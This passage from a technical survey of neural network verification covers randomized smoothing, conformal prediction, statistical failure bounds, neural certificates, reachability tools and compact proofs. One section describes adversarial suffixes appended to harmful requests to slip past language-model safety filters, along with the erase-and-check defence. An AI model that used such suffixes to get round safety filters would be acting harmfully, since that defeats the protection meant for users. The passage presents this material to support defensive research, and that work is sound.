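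Changing the shape of the noise cannot remove this dependence on d. Avrim Blum and colleagues proved in 2020 that if a noise distribution certifies per-pixel changes of ε for every possible base classifier, its standard deviation at almost every pixel must grow at least in proportion to ε√d. With Gaussian noise and a unanimous vote of 100,000 noisy copies, certifying per-pixel changes of 8/255 on the larger photograph requires a σ of about 3.2, more than three times the full range from black to white.

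Correlation between neighbouring pixels helps, because a classifier can average them to reduce the noise. Averaging blocks of 7 by 7 pixels turns the photograph into a 32 by 32 image and reduces σ from 3.2 to 0.46, which is the noise level needed to certify 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image. The coarse content is then no harder to recognise than in a CIFAR-10 image with that much noise. The noise mainly destroys the fine detail that a larger photograph is meant to capture.

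The barrier doesn't apply to every measure of change. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 75.7% on CIFAR-10 for changes whose absolute values add up to at most 3. A change of that size could move three of an image's 3,072 values from their minimum to their maximum.

Denoising models have made smoothing work much better on large photographs, though the formula for R is the same. In 2020, Hadi Salman and colleagues placed a denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier. Two years later, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in many steps, as the denoiser. They chose the step whose noise level matches σ, ran the model once, and passed the cleaned image to an existing classifier. The theorem applies to the denoiser and classifier together as f, so a poor denoiser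 can reduce accuracy or the radius but cannot invalidate a certificate.

Carlini and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 71% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, 14 percentage points above the best earlier result. On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, this radius covers a change of only a third of a brightness step per pixel if the change is spread evenly, but it can cover much larger changes to a small part of the photograph.

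### Certifying a set of answers

Conformal prediction returns a set of classes that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, say 90%. Suppose a developer takes 999 labelled images that the network did not train on and computes an error score for each, such as one minus the probability that the network gives the correct class. The 900th smallest score becomes the threshold. For a new image, the set contains every class whose error score is at most the threshold. If the new image comes from the same distribution as the others, the score of its correct class is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 1,000th among all the scores. The set therefore contains the correct class at least 90% of the time, regardless of how accurate the network is.

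The 90% is an average over all images, so the sets for a rare class may contain the correct answer far less often. The guarantee also fails under attack, because an altered image no longer comes from the same distribution. Robust versions enlarge the set to allow for the largest possible change in the scores. With a Lipschitz network, this only requires a fixed increase in the threshold. Smoothing requires estimating the scores from noisy copies of the image, and using few copies leaves a wide margin of error. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) describes a smoothing-based test with 64 copies per image that returned all ten CIFAR-10 classes for every test image, so the sets always contained the correct answer but didn't help identify it.

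Some verification tools also use conformal prediction. Kaulen and colleagues describe such a mode in the verifier NNV in their report on the 2025 verification competition. The mode can handle larger networks and inputs than NNV's other methods. A "proved" verdict from this mode is a statistical certificate.

### Bounding the failure rate of a whole system

A driving system or chatbot has no short formula for its permitted inputs, but a tester can still draw inputs at random and count failures. Suppose the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence:

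p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Three thousand tests without a failure bound the failure rate at about 0.1%. A bound of one in a billion requires about three billion tests without a failure, or about 4.7 billion if one fails. At a thousand images per second, three billion tests of an image classifier would take 35 days. Three billion conversations with a language model would cost $30 million at one cent each. Each new version of the system needs its own tests, unless something about its inner workings justifies applying the old result to it.

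Aviation requires functions such as flight control to have a failure probability of at most one in a billion per hour, according to Levy and Perl's *Bounding the Black Box* (2026). They propose that regulators set a maximum failure rate and a range of inputs for each high-risk AI system, and that a statistical test then determine whether the system passes. They apply the aviation figure to their example, a camera system for emergency braking.

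The RoMA test avoids billions of samples by assuming that the scores of wrong classes follow a normal distribution. It randomly perturbs an input many times and records the highest score that any wrong class receives each time. It checks whether these scores fit the assumption, transforming them first if necessary, and then uses the fitted curve to calculate how often a wrong class would exceed a set threshold. On the small ACAS Xu networks, where an exact count of failures is possible, the estimates differed from the true probabilities by less than 1%. RoMA took under 16 minutes, whereas the exact method took hours.

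That agreement doesn't support claims about failure rates of one in a billion, because an error of just under 1% is nearly ten million times larger than that rate. On a normal curve, an event that rare lies six standard deviations from the mean, too far out for a sample of a thousand points to check the fit. Suppose one perturbation in a million triggers a failure that the curve doesn't predict. A sample of a thousand would miss all such perturbations 99.9% of the time, and the scores could still pass the test for normality.

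A second tool, gRoMA, averages the results over many inputs and adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality. Levy and Perl suggest using this inequality to calculate in advance how many inputs are needed. A margin of one in a billion with 99% confidence requires about 2.3 × 10^18 inputs. Counting failures directly would need only 4.6 billion tests if none failed. Comparing rates per hour with rates per image also requires a conversion, since a camera that takes 30 images per second produces 108,000 in an hour.

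### A changed distribution or an adversary

Suppose 3,000 tests without a failure bound the failure rate at 0.1%, and 1% of the tests took place in rain. All the failures could occur in rain, at a rate as high as 10%. In a city where it rains 30% of the time, the overall rate could then reach 3%. In general, if no kind of input becomes more than k times as common as it was in testing, the failure rate is at most k times the original bound. The tests give no bound for inputs that could never have appeared in them.

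An adversary can look for the failures that random tests rarely find. If one in a million random variations of a request succeeds, an attacker who tries a million of them has a 63% chance of at least one success. An attack guided by the network's gradients may need far fewer attempts. Levy and Perl's certificate excludes deliberate attacks and inputs outside the tested range. Randomized smoothing covers attacks within its radius, because the system adds the noise after the attacker has chosen the input.

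### Language models

A test of a language model samples both the prompt and the random choices the model makes while writing its answer. A bound on the failure rate covers both, provided the prompts resemble those of real users. Levy and Perl cite evidence that leading models switch between refusing a harmful request and complying with it in 5 to 20% of cases after minor changes in its form. A sample that presents every request in one standard format can therefore give the wrong failure rate.

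The tests also have to be independent. If a tester fills each of 100 templates with 100 different names, the 10,000 prompts may contain little more information than 100 independent ones, since prompts from the same template tend to fail together. The judge that detects failures is often another language model, and if it misses a fifth of them, zero reported failures in n tests bound the true rate at about 3.75/n instead of 3/n. If each test is an hour-long agent task, the 3,000 tests needed for a bound of 0.1% take 3,000 hours of operation.

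RoMA's assumption that scores are normally distributed often fails for language. When testers replaced random characters to imitate typing errors, the scores frequently failed the test for normality even after transformation. In an exhaustive check, the estimates were still accurate, at 94.44% against a true value of 94.61% and 93.94% against 93.84%. Levy and Perl accept that such results cannot count as formal certificates. They suggest replacing words with similar ones instead, which usually produces normal scores but certifies the model against word substitutions rather than typing errors.

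A short deductive argument can extend a statistical bound to cover some attacks on language models. Many attacks append a string of meaningless text to a harmful request so that a safety filter no longer recognises it. In 2023, Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed a defence called erase-and-check. To protect against additions of up to 20 tokens, it runs the filter on the full prompt and on the 20 shorter versions made by erasing the last token, the last two, and so on. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version. If the attacker appended at most 20 tokens, one version is the original request, so the attack cannot hide a request that the filter would have caught without it. If the filter catches all of 3,000 harmful requests drawn at random from some distribution, then with 95% confidence erase-and-check misses at most 0.1% of requests from that distribution, with or without such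 an addition.

The extra checks also give the filter more chances to block a harmless prompt. If each of the 21 checks had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the program would block 19% of harmless prompts. The number of checks rises quickly when the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, because there are 161,700 ways to erase three tokens from a 100-token prompt. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the request.

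## Learned proposals checked by symbolic verifiers

Finding a proof is usually much harder than checking one. In the payment example, someone had to think of the invariant s + b = 200, but confirming that a payment preserves it takes one line of arithmetic. A trained model can therefore propose an invariant, a controller or an entire proof, and a sound checker can verify it. Even if the model is unreliable, the checker rejects its wrong proposals, so they only waste computing time.

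### The proposal loop

Many verification tasks need a certificate c, such as an invariant, that satisfies some condition φ everywhere:

find c such that, for all x in X: φ(c, x).

Counterexample-guided synthesis divides this task between two programs.

1. A learner finds a c that satisfies φ at every point in a finite sample.
2. A verifier searches all of X for a point where φ fails.
3. If the verifier proves that there is no such point, c is a valid certificate. If it finds one, the learner adds the point to its sample and tries again.

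A system with two state variables, x and y, updates once a second, changing x to 0.5x + 0.8y and y to 0.5y. To prove that it approaches (0, 0) from any starting state, it is enough to find a function V that is zero at that point, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. The learner tries V = |x| + c|y| and can adjust c. Since |x| equals max(0, x) + max(0, −x), V is a very small ReLU network.

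The learner starts with c = 1. The verifier finds a counterexample at (0, 1), where V is 1 but rises to 1.3 at the next state, (0.8, 0.5). V falls from this point only if 0.8 + 0.5c < c, so c must exceed 1.6, and the learner chooses 2. V after one step is now at most 0.5|x| + 1.8|y|, which is below |x| + 2|y| everywhere except at the origin, so the verifier accepts.

The loop may never finish, either because the learner cannot express a valid certificate or because each repair causes a new violation elsewhere. An incomplete verifier may also return "unknown", which gives the learner no new point to train on. The system may still be safe in all these cases.

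### Certificates for control systems

A neural certificate is a trained function that implies safety or stability once a verifier has proved certain inequalities about it. Let f(x) be the state that follows x when a given controller is in charge. A Lyapunov function V shows that the system settles at a target state, here 0. Within some region that the system cannot leave, it must satisfy:

- V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other x
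- V(f(x)) < V(x) for every x other than 0

A barrier function B shows that the system never reaches an unsafe state:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state
- if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(f(x)) ≤ 0

The barrier conditions describe an invariant like the one for the payment rule, and the same induction shows that it holds for unlimited time. In the example above, B = |x| + 2|y| − 3 proves that |x| never exceeds 3 if the system starts with |x| + 2|y| ≤ 3. The simpler choice |x| − 3 fails because the state (3, 3) leads to x = 3.9. For a system that changes continuously, the conditions on f(x) become conditions on the rate at which V or B changes.

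A program can train such a function by penalising each sampled state according to how much it violates an inequality, for example with the penalty max(0, V(f(x)) − V(x) + m), where m is a small safety margin. In *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) apply the full loop to a function much like a barrier. The states where this function is negative form a "feasible region", in which every state is safe and which the controller never lets the system leave.

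Training has three stages. Pre-training on random states gives a rough approximation, which usually has many counterexamples. Because a verifier returns only one of these at a time, a fast gradient search first finds them in batches, and training removes them. Once the search finds almost no more, a mixed-integer verifier replaces it and runs until it has proved the conditions for every state.

During this training, the region tends to shrink with each repair, because an empty region satisfies both conditions and a smaller one is generally easier to make valid. In some experiments it disappeared. To counter this, Yang and colleagues add a penalty for leaving out safe states from which the system enters the region in one step, since those states are also feasible. They also train neighbouring states to activate the same ReLUs, which reduces the number of cases the verifier has to check.

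The Cersyve-9 benchmark has nine control tasks with two to six state variables, and the method produced a verified function for all nine. For a system with four state variables, verifying even a relatively small network could take more than two hours on an ordinary computer. Most earlier methods handled fewer than four state variables. Two earlier projects had verified Lyapunov functions for six-variable models of a humanoid and a quadrotor, but training took hours and the certified regions were small.

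The networks in these problems are tiny. Kaulen and colleagues list 1,000 to 4,000 parameters for the version of Cersyve used in the 2025 verification competition. A related benchmark on quadrotor stability has six inputs and 275 parameters. It models the quadrotor's motion with a small trained network, so a proof applies to the real aircraft only to the extent that this approximation is accurate.

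### Why the cost rises with the number of state variables

A robustness proof for an image covers a small neighbourhood of one input, but a certificate has to satisfy its inequalities over the whole range of states, where far more of the ReLUs can be either on or off. This space grows quickly with the number of variables. The older approach of computing the answer on a grid, with 50 intervals per variable, needs 2,500 cells for two variables and about 15.6 billion for six.

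Counterexamples also become harder to find as the number of variables grows. Suppose the inequalities fail in a box that spans a tenth of each variable's range. That box fills a hundredth of the space with two variables, but only a millionth with six. Random sampling then rarely hits it, so the verifier has to do more of the search.

The formula to verify is also larger than the certificate. The condition V(f(x)) < V(x) contains two copies of V, with the system's dynamics and the controller between them. Before 2026, the competition's standard format could not express a property that applies one network twice, so designers had to combine the copies into one larger network. According to Ladner and colleagues, the new version of the format allows several applications directly, which simplifies writing such problems but not solving them.

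The Lyapunov condition is especially hard to verify near the target, because the difference between V(x) and V(f(x)) approaches zero there. Close enough to the target, any fixed error in the verifier's bounds exceeds that difference. A practical proof may therefore exclude a small neighbourhood of the target and show only that the system reaches that neighbourhood.

One way to reduce the number of repairs is to train with bounds that cover whole cells of the state space, much like the interval-bound training of image classifiers. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) does this for systems with random disturbances. Its controller-design experiments required at least a 95% probability of reaching a goal without entering an unsafe state. This is a deductive certificate about a probability, and it depends on the assumed noise model, not on sampled runs. The method outperformed an earlier one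 that trained on samples and verified afterwards, but it still scaled to only five state variables.

### Proofs for a limited time

Reachability analysis can handle more state variables because it needs no certificate. It starts with a set of initial states. For each control step, it computes a set that contains every state the system could be in after that step. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the steps computed. The sets also contain some states that cannot occur, and this error can accumulate from step to step, so the method usually can't prove safety for unlimited time.

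*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on twelve problems with neural controllers. The table gives the time three of them needed for a proof. The fourth, immrax, assumes that the controller responds continuously instead of at fixed intervals, so its results are for slightly different systems.

| System | State variables | Period covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
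|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | No proof |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 6 s | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | 1 s | No proof | 67 s | 825 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | No proof |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | No proof | No result | No proof |

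The quadrotor problem is smaller than its twelve variables suggest, because six of them start at exactly zero. CROWN-Reach still had to divide the initial states into 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach could prove the property only for a set of initial states a hundred times narrower in each of the six variables whose initial values vary.

The docking problem has four state variables, but no tool has solved it. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to its safety rule, the only nonlinear one in the competition. For the navigation robot, the training method matters more than the number of variables. Its two controllers have the same architecture, but CORA needed 180 times as long for the one without robust training.

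All the controllers have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The problems have not changed since 2025, and the tools' verdicts were essentially the same in both years, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some problems.

### Neural model checking

Learned certificates can also be used to check chips and software. Model checking determines whether every run of a system satisfies a property, including one about the future, such as "every request eventually gets an answer". A ranking function can prove this property by assigning every state a non-negative whole number that falls at each step while a request is waiting. Since the number can't fall forever, an answer must eventually arrive.

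Ranking functions are hard to find but easy to check, because the check only compares each state with the next one. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) trained networks on random runs of hardware designs and used a solver to check the resulting certificates for all states. The paper reports better performance than leading academic and commercial model checkers on a set of standard designs. The networks serve as certificates for ordinary circuits and are not themselves the systems being verified.

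### Joining a network proof to a symbolic proof

For many control problems, engineers already know which actions are safe and can prove it without a neural network. A learner then only has to produce a controller that always picks one of those actions, and doesn't have to find a certificate.

Consider a car that follows another on a straight road. Let p be the gap in metres, v the speed at which it is closing, and B the strongest possible braking. The car can avoid a collision as long as p > v²/(2B). If the controller chooses an acceleration a and keeps it for T seconds, and the gap is still closing at the end, the condition for the next decision is

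p > vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2B).

With v = 10 m/s, B = 5 m/s² and T = 1 s, keeping a constant speed requires a gap of more than 20 metres. Accelerating at 2 m/s² requires more than 25.4 metres. At a gap of 22 metres, a network may hold speed or brake, depending on comfort or fuel use, but it may not accelerate at 2 m/s². The set of all permitted choices is called a control envelope.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, by Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, uses such an envelope to split the proof between an interactive prover and a network verifier. Differential dynamic logic is a logic for programs that interact with continuously changing quantities, such as speed and distance. A person uses KeYmaera X, an interactive prover for this logic, to prove that every controller that stays within the envelope is safe for unlimited time. An existing tool then converts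 the envelope into a formula about the controller's inputs and outputs. The network verifier searches for a state that satisfies the invariant and in which the network's action violates the formula. If no such state exists, the safety theorem holds for the system with the network in control.

Like the condition above, these formulas often contain squares and products, which most network verifiers can't handle. N³V, a tool by Teuber and colleagues, first encloses the curves between straight lines and passes the easier problem to an existing verifier. If the verifier finds a possible counterexample, N³V takes the surrounding region in which every ReLU stays either active or inactive. The network is linear there, so an SMT solver can check the original formula exactly, using only the network's few inputs as variables.

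N³V checked eight networks for vertical collision avoidance between aircraft, one for each previous instruction to the pilot. Each network has 270 ReLUs. For an intruder in level flight, N³V proved two networks safe, in 17 and 21 minutes. It found the other six unsafe and took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours to list every region of failure, up to 49,428 for one network. In one counterexample, the network outputs an instruction to climb and then one to descend, which leads to a near collision six seconds later.

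The two proofs exclude cases in which the network advises that there is no conflict. They also don't cover intruders that climb or descend, and a partial search of those cases found counterexamples for the same two networks. One of the proofs needed the exact check because the approximation alone produced false counterexamples.

Teuber and colleagues also trained a controller to steer an airship in wind. It performed very well on average, but the verifier showed that it was unsafe in large parts of the input space, where only unlikely gusts would cause a failure. They say the main obstacle to further case studies is the shortage of controllers that are safe for unlimited time.

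### Vehicle and the embedding gap

Combining two provers means translating the specification for each one. An engineer may write a safety rule in metres, while the network receives numbers scaled to between 0 and 1. If someone rewrites the rule by hand for each prover, the two may prove slightly different things. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, call this problem the embedding gap. Their tool, Vehicle, takes one specification in ordinary units and generates a training loss, queries for a network verifier and a statement for an interactive theorem prover.

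The example is a car on a road six metres wide in a crosswind. The wind may shift by at most 1 unit per time step, and the sensor may be wrong by up to 0.25 metres. The network receives the current reading r and the previous reading q, and outputs a change in sideways velocity c. The proof has three lemmas.

**The symbolic lemma.** The car stays on the road if, whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre, the controller satisfies

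|c + 2r − q| < 1.25.

The expression 2r − q extends the car's recent motion by one step, and c adds the controller's correction. Errors in the readings can shift this prediction by at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75 metres, and the wind can add 1 metre. The true position is therefore less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre, so the car is still on the road. The next reading is then within 3.25 metres of the centre, so the same argument applies at the next step. Daggitt and colleagues prove this by induction in Agda, an interactive theorem prover.

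**The translation lemma.** The network's inputs are x₀ = (r + 4)/8 and x₁ = (q + 4)/8. Vehicle converts the bound on c + 2r − q into two queries. An input satisfies the first if 16x₀ − 8x₁ + c ≤ 2.75 and the second if 16x₀ − 8x₁ + c ≥ 5.25. An input that satisfies either query is a counterexample to the bound.

**The network lemma.** The verifier Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, shows that neither query has a solution for the trained weights.

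Neither prover could easily do the other's part. According to Daggitt and colleagues, the largest network anyone had verified entirely inside an interactive prover had a few hundred neurons. Marabou cannot do induction over unlimited time.

### A verified controller for antibiotic doses

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) applies Vehicle to the dosing of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. Every 12 hours, a network with two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 neurons, receives the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and proposes a dose. The goal is to prove that the concentration never exceeds a limit L, however long the treatment lasts.

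They use a simple model in which the body absorbs each dose at a rate kₐ and eliminates it at a rate kₑ. A dose D, spread over a volume V, adds this concentration after t hours:

C(D, t) = D·kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)).

The concentration from one dose peaks after ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ) hours. The height of the peak is proportional to the dose, so we can write it as K·D, where K depends only on the patient. If c is the current concentration, the network has to satisfy

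c + K·D ≤ L.

This is linear in the network's input and output, even though the model contains exponentials. With illustrative values of kₐ = 1 and kₑ = 0.1 per hour and a volume of 50 litres, a 1,000 mg dose raises the concentration by at most about 15.5 mg per litre. If the limit is 40 mg per litre and the current concentration is 30 mg per litre, the network may give at most about 646 mg.

Marabou verifies this inequality for the network, and a Rocq proof extends the result to any number of doses. The proof assumes that the interval between doses is at least as long as the time to the peak, so the drug from all earlier doses is already decreasing when a new dose is given. The total concentration can't rise above its level at that moment plus the new dose's peak, and the inequality keeps that sum at or below L.

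| System | Proved symbolically | Translation | Proved about the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, Teuber and colleagues | Advice within the envelope never leads to a collision (KeYmaera X) | Envelope to input-output formula | Its advice stays within the envelope (N³V) |
| Car, Daggitt and colleagues | A controller that meets the bound keeps the car on the road (Agda) | Metres to scaled inputs (Vehicle) | It meets the bound (Marabou) |
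| Drug doses, Sirman and colleagues | Safe single doses imply a safe total at all times (Rocq) | Clinical units to scaled inputs (Vehicle) | Each proposed dose is safe (Marabou) |

The theorem in *Vancomycert* is weaker than its description suggests. Its formula for the total concentration adds up only the doses the controller has given. Any drug already in the patient's blood at the start affects the first dose, but the formula leaves it out, so the theorem bounds the full concentration only for patients who start with none. The inequality proved for the network is strong enough to support a better theorem, in which the total includes the initial amount as it decays over time.

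The specification also does not prevent underdosing, since a controller that gave almost no drug would satisfy it. Sirman and colleagues trained their controller on simulated patients to show that the method works, and did not evaluate how well it treats an infection. The model also assumes an oral dose, but hospitals normally give vancomycin intravenously for bloodstream infections because the gut absorbs very little of it.

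Vehicle passes Marabou's result to Rocq as an axiom, so Rocq's proof kernel does not check the whole argument, and a bug in Vehicle or Marabou could invalidate the theorem. Rocq could check the result itself if Marabou supplied a detailed proof. SMTCoq already lets Rocq check proofs from ordinary SMT solvers in this way. The Rocq proof is general, but Marabou checks the network for particular values of kₐ, kₑ and V, so a patient with different values needs a new check.

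To prove that a value is at most L, a verifier searches for one strictly above L, but Marabou doesn't support strict inequalities. Sirman and colleagues therefore proved that the value is strictly below L. This is impossible when the concentration is already at L, since even a dose of zero leaves it there. For the top 1% of the range, they instead proved that the proposed dose is below a tiny threshold and treated it as zero.

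### Learned guidance for automatic provers

A network can also help a symbolic prover decide what to try next. A SAT solver repeatedly chooses a variable and tests a value for it. The order of these choices can greatly affect how long the search takes, but it can't make the answer wrong.

In *Guiding High-Performance SAT Solvers with Unsat-Core Predictions*, Selsam and Bjørner (2019) trained a network to predict which variables appear in an unsatisfiable core, a subset of a formula's clauses that is contradictory by itself. These variables are probably worth trying first. To get about 150,000 training examples, they split difficult formulas into easier ones, had a solver refute them, and extracted the core variables from each proof.

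A solver assigns tens of thousands of values per second, while one run of the network on a large formula can take a second or more. The network therefore ran only occasionally, to reset the solver's priorities. Within the standard limit of 5,000 seconds, three modified solvers solved 6%, 10% and 11% more problems from the 2018 SAT competition than the originals. On a set of hard scheduling problems the gain was 20%, but the training data included easier pieces of those problems.

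First-order provers, which reason about statements such as "every number has a successor", must similarly choose which statement to process next. They combine known statements to derive new ones and soon have far too many to explore. In 2017, Sarah Loos and colleagues trained networks to make this choice for the prover E.

### Language models that write proofs and verified programs

Language models can write the proof itself, either all at once or one step at a time. The theorem is stated in a formal language such as Lean, and the proof kernel checks the result. Training can use these checks to reward correct proofs without a human grader. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof this way, and it solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad after people had translated the problems into Lean by hand.

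Feedback from Lean is less informative than a counterexample from a network verifier, which shows a specific point where the proposed certificate is wrong. When Lean rejects a proof, the theorem may still be true, and the error message shows only where this attempt failed.

For software, a model writes a program together with the invariants or proof that a verifier needs. In languages such as Dafny, an SMT solver then fills in most of the small proof steps. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc et al., 2025) tested whether language models could write programs that provably meet formal specifications. The success rates were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust), and 27% in Lean. The problem sets differ, but part of the gap is probably due to Lean leaving more of the proof to the model.

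Ye and colleagues (2025) tested code, specification and proof writing separately in *VERINA*, a benchmark of 189 programming problems in Lean. With one attempt per problem, the best general-purpose model wrote correct code for over 60% of the problems and a sound and complete specification for about half. It completed fewer than 5% of the proofs. Such figures go out of date quickly. Bursuc and colleagues found that success on an older Dafny benchmark rose from 68% to 96% in about a year.

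Language models now write verifiers too. Vibecheck, a network verifier that its developers built with Claude Code, finished second in the 2026 competition. Its counterexamples are as easy to confirm as any others, but a false claim to have proved a property is much harder to catch. Ladner and colleagues explain that the organisers generally don't know the right answer in advance. The organisers award 10 points for a correct result and subtract 150 for a wrong one, but they can identify a wrong proof only when some tool produces a valid counterexample.

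### Weak and vacuous specifications

A checker can't determine whether a specification expresses what the user wanted. Suppose a model is asked to write a sorting program, and the specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, with the same number of copies of each.

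A specification can also be vacuous, meaning it holds only because no input meets its conditions. If it covers only lists that are both empty and longer than three items, every program satisfies it. This can happen by accident when two of a specification's many assumptions contradict each other. A model that writes both the program and the specification may also produce a weak specification because it is easier to prove.

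Some proofs are more obviously incomplete. Lean accepts the word "sorry" in place of a missing step, though it issues a warning, and a file can introduce an axiom that assumes the desired result. An automatic check can catch both because Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on.

Other tests can detect many weak specifications. A solver can search for an input that meets all the assumptions, and finding one rules out the vacuous case. Developers can also run the specification on examples with known answers, or put bugs in a correct program. If the altered program still passes verification although its output is wrong, the specification is too weak.

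## Proofs that use a network's internal structure

A network verifier searches through combinations of ReLU states without information about what the network has learned to do. Engineers who prove software correct usually know how the program works, and the invariants they write let them skip most cases. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which algorithm a network's weights implement, and some have tested whether that knowledge can shorten proofs too.

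### Finding the largest of K numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained small transformers to output the largest of K whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has one attention layer with one head and no ReLUs, and represents each number by 32 values. In the main experiment K is 4, so there are about 16.8 million possible input sequences. The 151 networks, trained from different random starts, averaged 99.92% accuracy.

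The aim was to prove a lower bound on accuracy over all sequences. Each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a calculation, applied to any network's weights, never overestimates that network's accuracy. The second is the calculation itself, run on one network's weights to get its bound. The calculation makes up nearly all of the proof, so its number of arithmetic operations is a good measure of the proof's length.

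The simplest proof runs the network on every sequence. This takes about 140 trillion operations for K = 4. For K = 20 it would take roughly 10^21 times the computation used to train GPT-3.

To find a shorter proof, Gross and colleagues examined how the networks solve the task. The attention layer weights each number almost entirely by its size. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so the largest number usually dominates. The layer then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights. The order of the numbers and a direct connection from the last number to the output hardly matter. Sequences such as (59, 59, 60, 59) are among the hardest, because the 60 receives only about 53% of the total weight.

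This structure greatly reduces the number of cases to check. Because attention computes a weighted average, a network that handles certain simple sequences correctly must also handle mixtures of them. To prove that it answers 60 for (10, 30, 60, 20), it is enough to check sequences that end in 20, have 60 as their maximum, and contain at most one other value, either 10 or 30. The number of combinations to check then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, however long the sequences are. This "cubic" proof takes about 34 million operations and guarantees 95.3% accuracy. For K = 20, it still guarantees 88.4% and takes under two minutes.

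Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies, 100 of them shorter than cubic. The table gives average results for some of them at K = 4.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging correction | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention and direct connection | 2 million | 61.0% |

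The sub-cubic proofs are shorter because they find the worst case for each part of the network separately, but, like interval bounds, they can combine worst cases that never occur together. If one part contributes y to a score and another contributes −y, where y lies between 0 and 10, the separate minimums add up to −10 instead of 0. The averaging correction moves the predictable portion of one part into the other before taking minimums, which eliminates the error in this example.

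The bounds were also tighter for networks that matched the explanation more closely, even among proofs of the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade interpretations for accuracy, which should tighten the bound, and for simplicity, which should shorten the proof.

These proofs are an inefficient way to measure accuracy. A test on 10,000 random sequences would produce about eight errors, enough to conclude with 95% confidence that accuracy is at least 99.85%. The compact proof establishes a lower minimum accuracy, but with certainty.

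### Errors that accumulate

An explanation of a trained network always leaves something out. In these transformers, one pattern, the preference for larger numbers, almost entirely describes the matrix that determines attention. That pattern's strength is about 7,800, and the next strongest pattern's is 13. The remainder is small, and a proof can bound it with fairly little computation after examining the matrix as a whole.

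But the matrix is a product of several smaller ones. When Gross and colleagues simplified each factor separately, they had to assume that the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

For example, if 10,000 errors are each +0.01 or −0.01, their total could be as large as 100. If the signs are independent and equally likely, the total is typically around 1. A proof has to allow for 100 unless it can show that the signs don't all align, and there may be no short way to show that. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace the worst case with a typical case, which would give up the guarantee.

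### Modular addition and automated proofs

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to a layer of 512 ReLUs. Their networks add two numbers modulo 59, so 58 + 3 gives 2. Earlier researchers had found that such networks represent numbers as angles, but had checked the ReLU layer's behavior only by running it on all inputs.

Yip and colleagues discovered that the layer approximates an integral. For inputs a and b, a possible answer c, and a frequency k that is a multiple of 2π/59, the integral is

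∫ max(0, cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

taken over angles φ from −π to π. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron evaluates the curve at one angle, and its outgoing weight acts as the width of a rectangle. Adding the neurons' outputs approximates the area under the curve.

The error of such an approximation depends on how fast the curve can change and how far apart the angles are. One pass through the neurons therefore bounds the error for every a, b and c. For the four main frequencies of one network, the proved bound was 48% to 70% of the integral's average size, while the actual error was 3% to 5%. The proof ignores the way errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancel. It also covers only one component of the layer, so it doesn't establish the network's accuracy.

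The integral does not fully explain the network. For some pairs a and b, it gives every answer nearly the same score. The neurons also respond weakly to a second frequency, usually twice the first, and this response helps separate the answers in those cases.

Failed proofs can reveal gaps in an explanation of a network. Two earlier studies had claimed to explain networks trained on group operations, such as composing permutations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) found structure that both had missed. Compact proofs based on its new explanation gave useful bounds for a large fraction of the networks tested, and many of the others did not fit that explanation.

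It is easier to prove properties of idealised networks than of trained ones. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) constructs networks for modular addition from cosine or square waves with random phases, and proves that they almost surely reach perfect accuracy as the number of neurons goes to infinity. This result does not cover a trained network with a few hundred neurons, which needs a separate proof.

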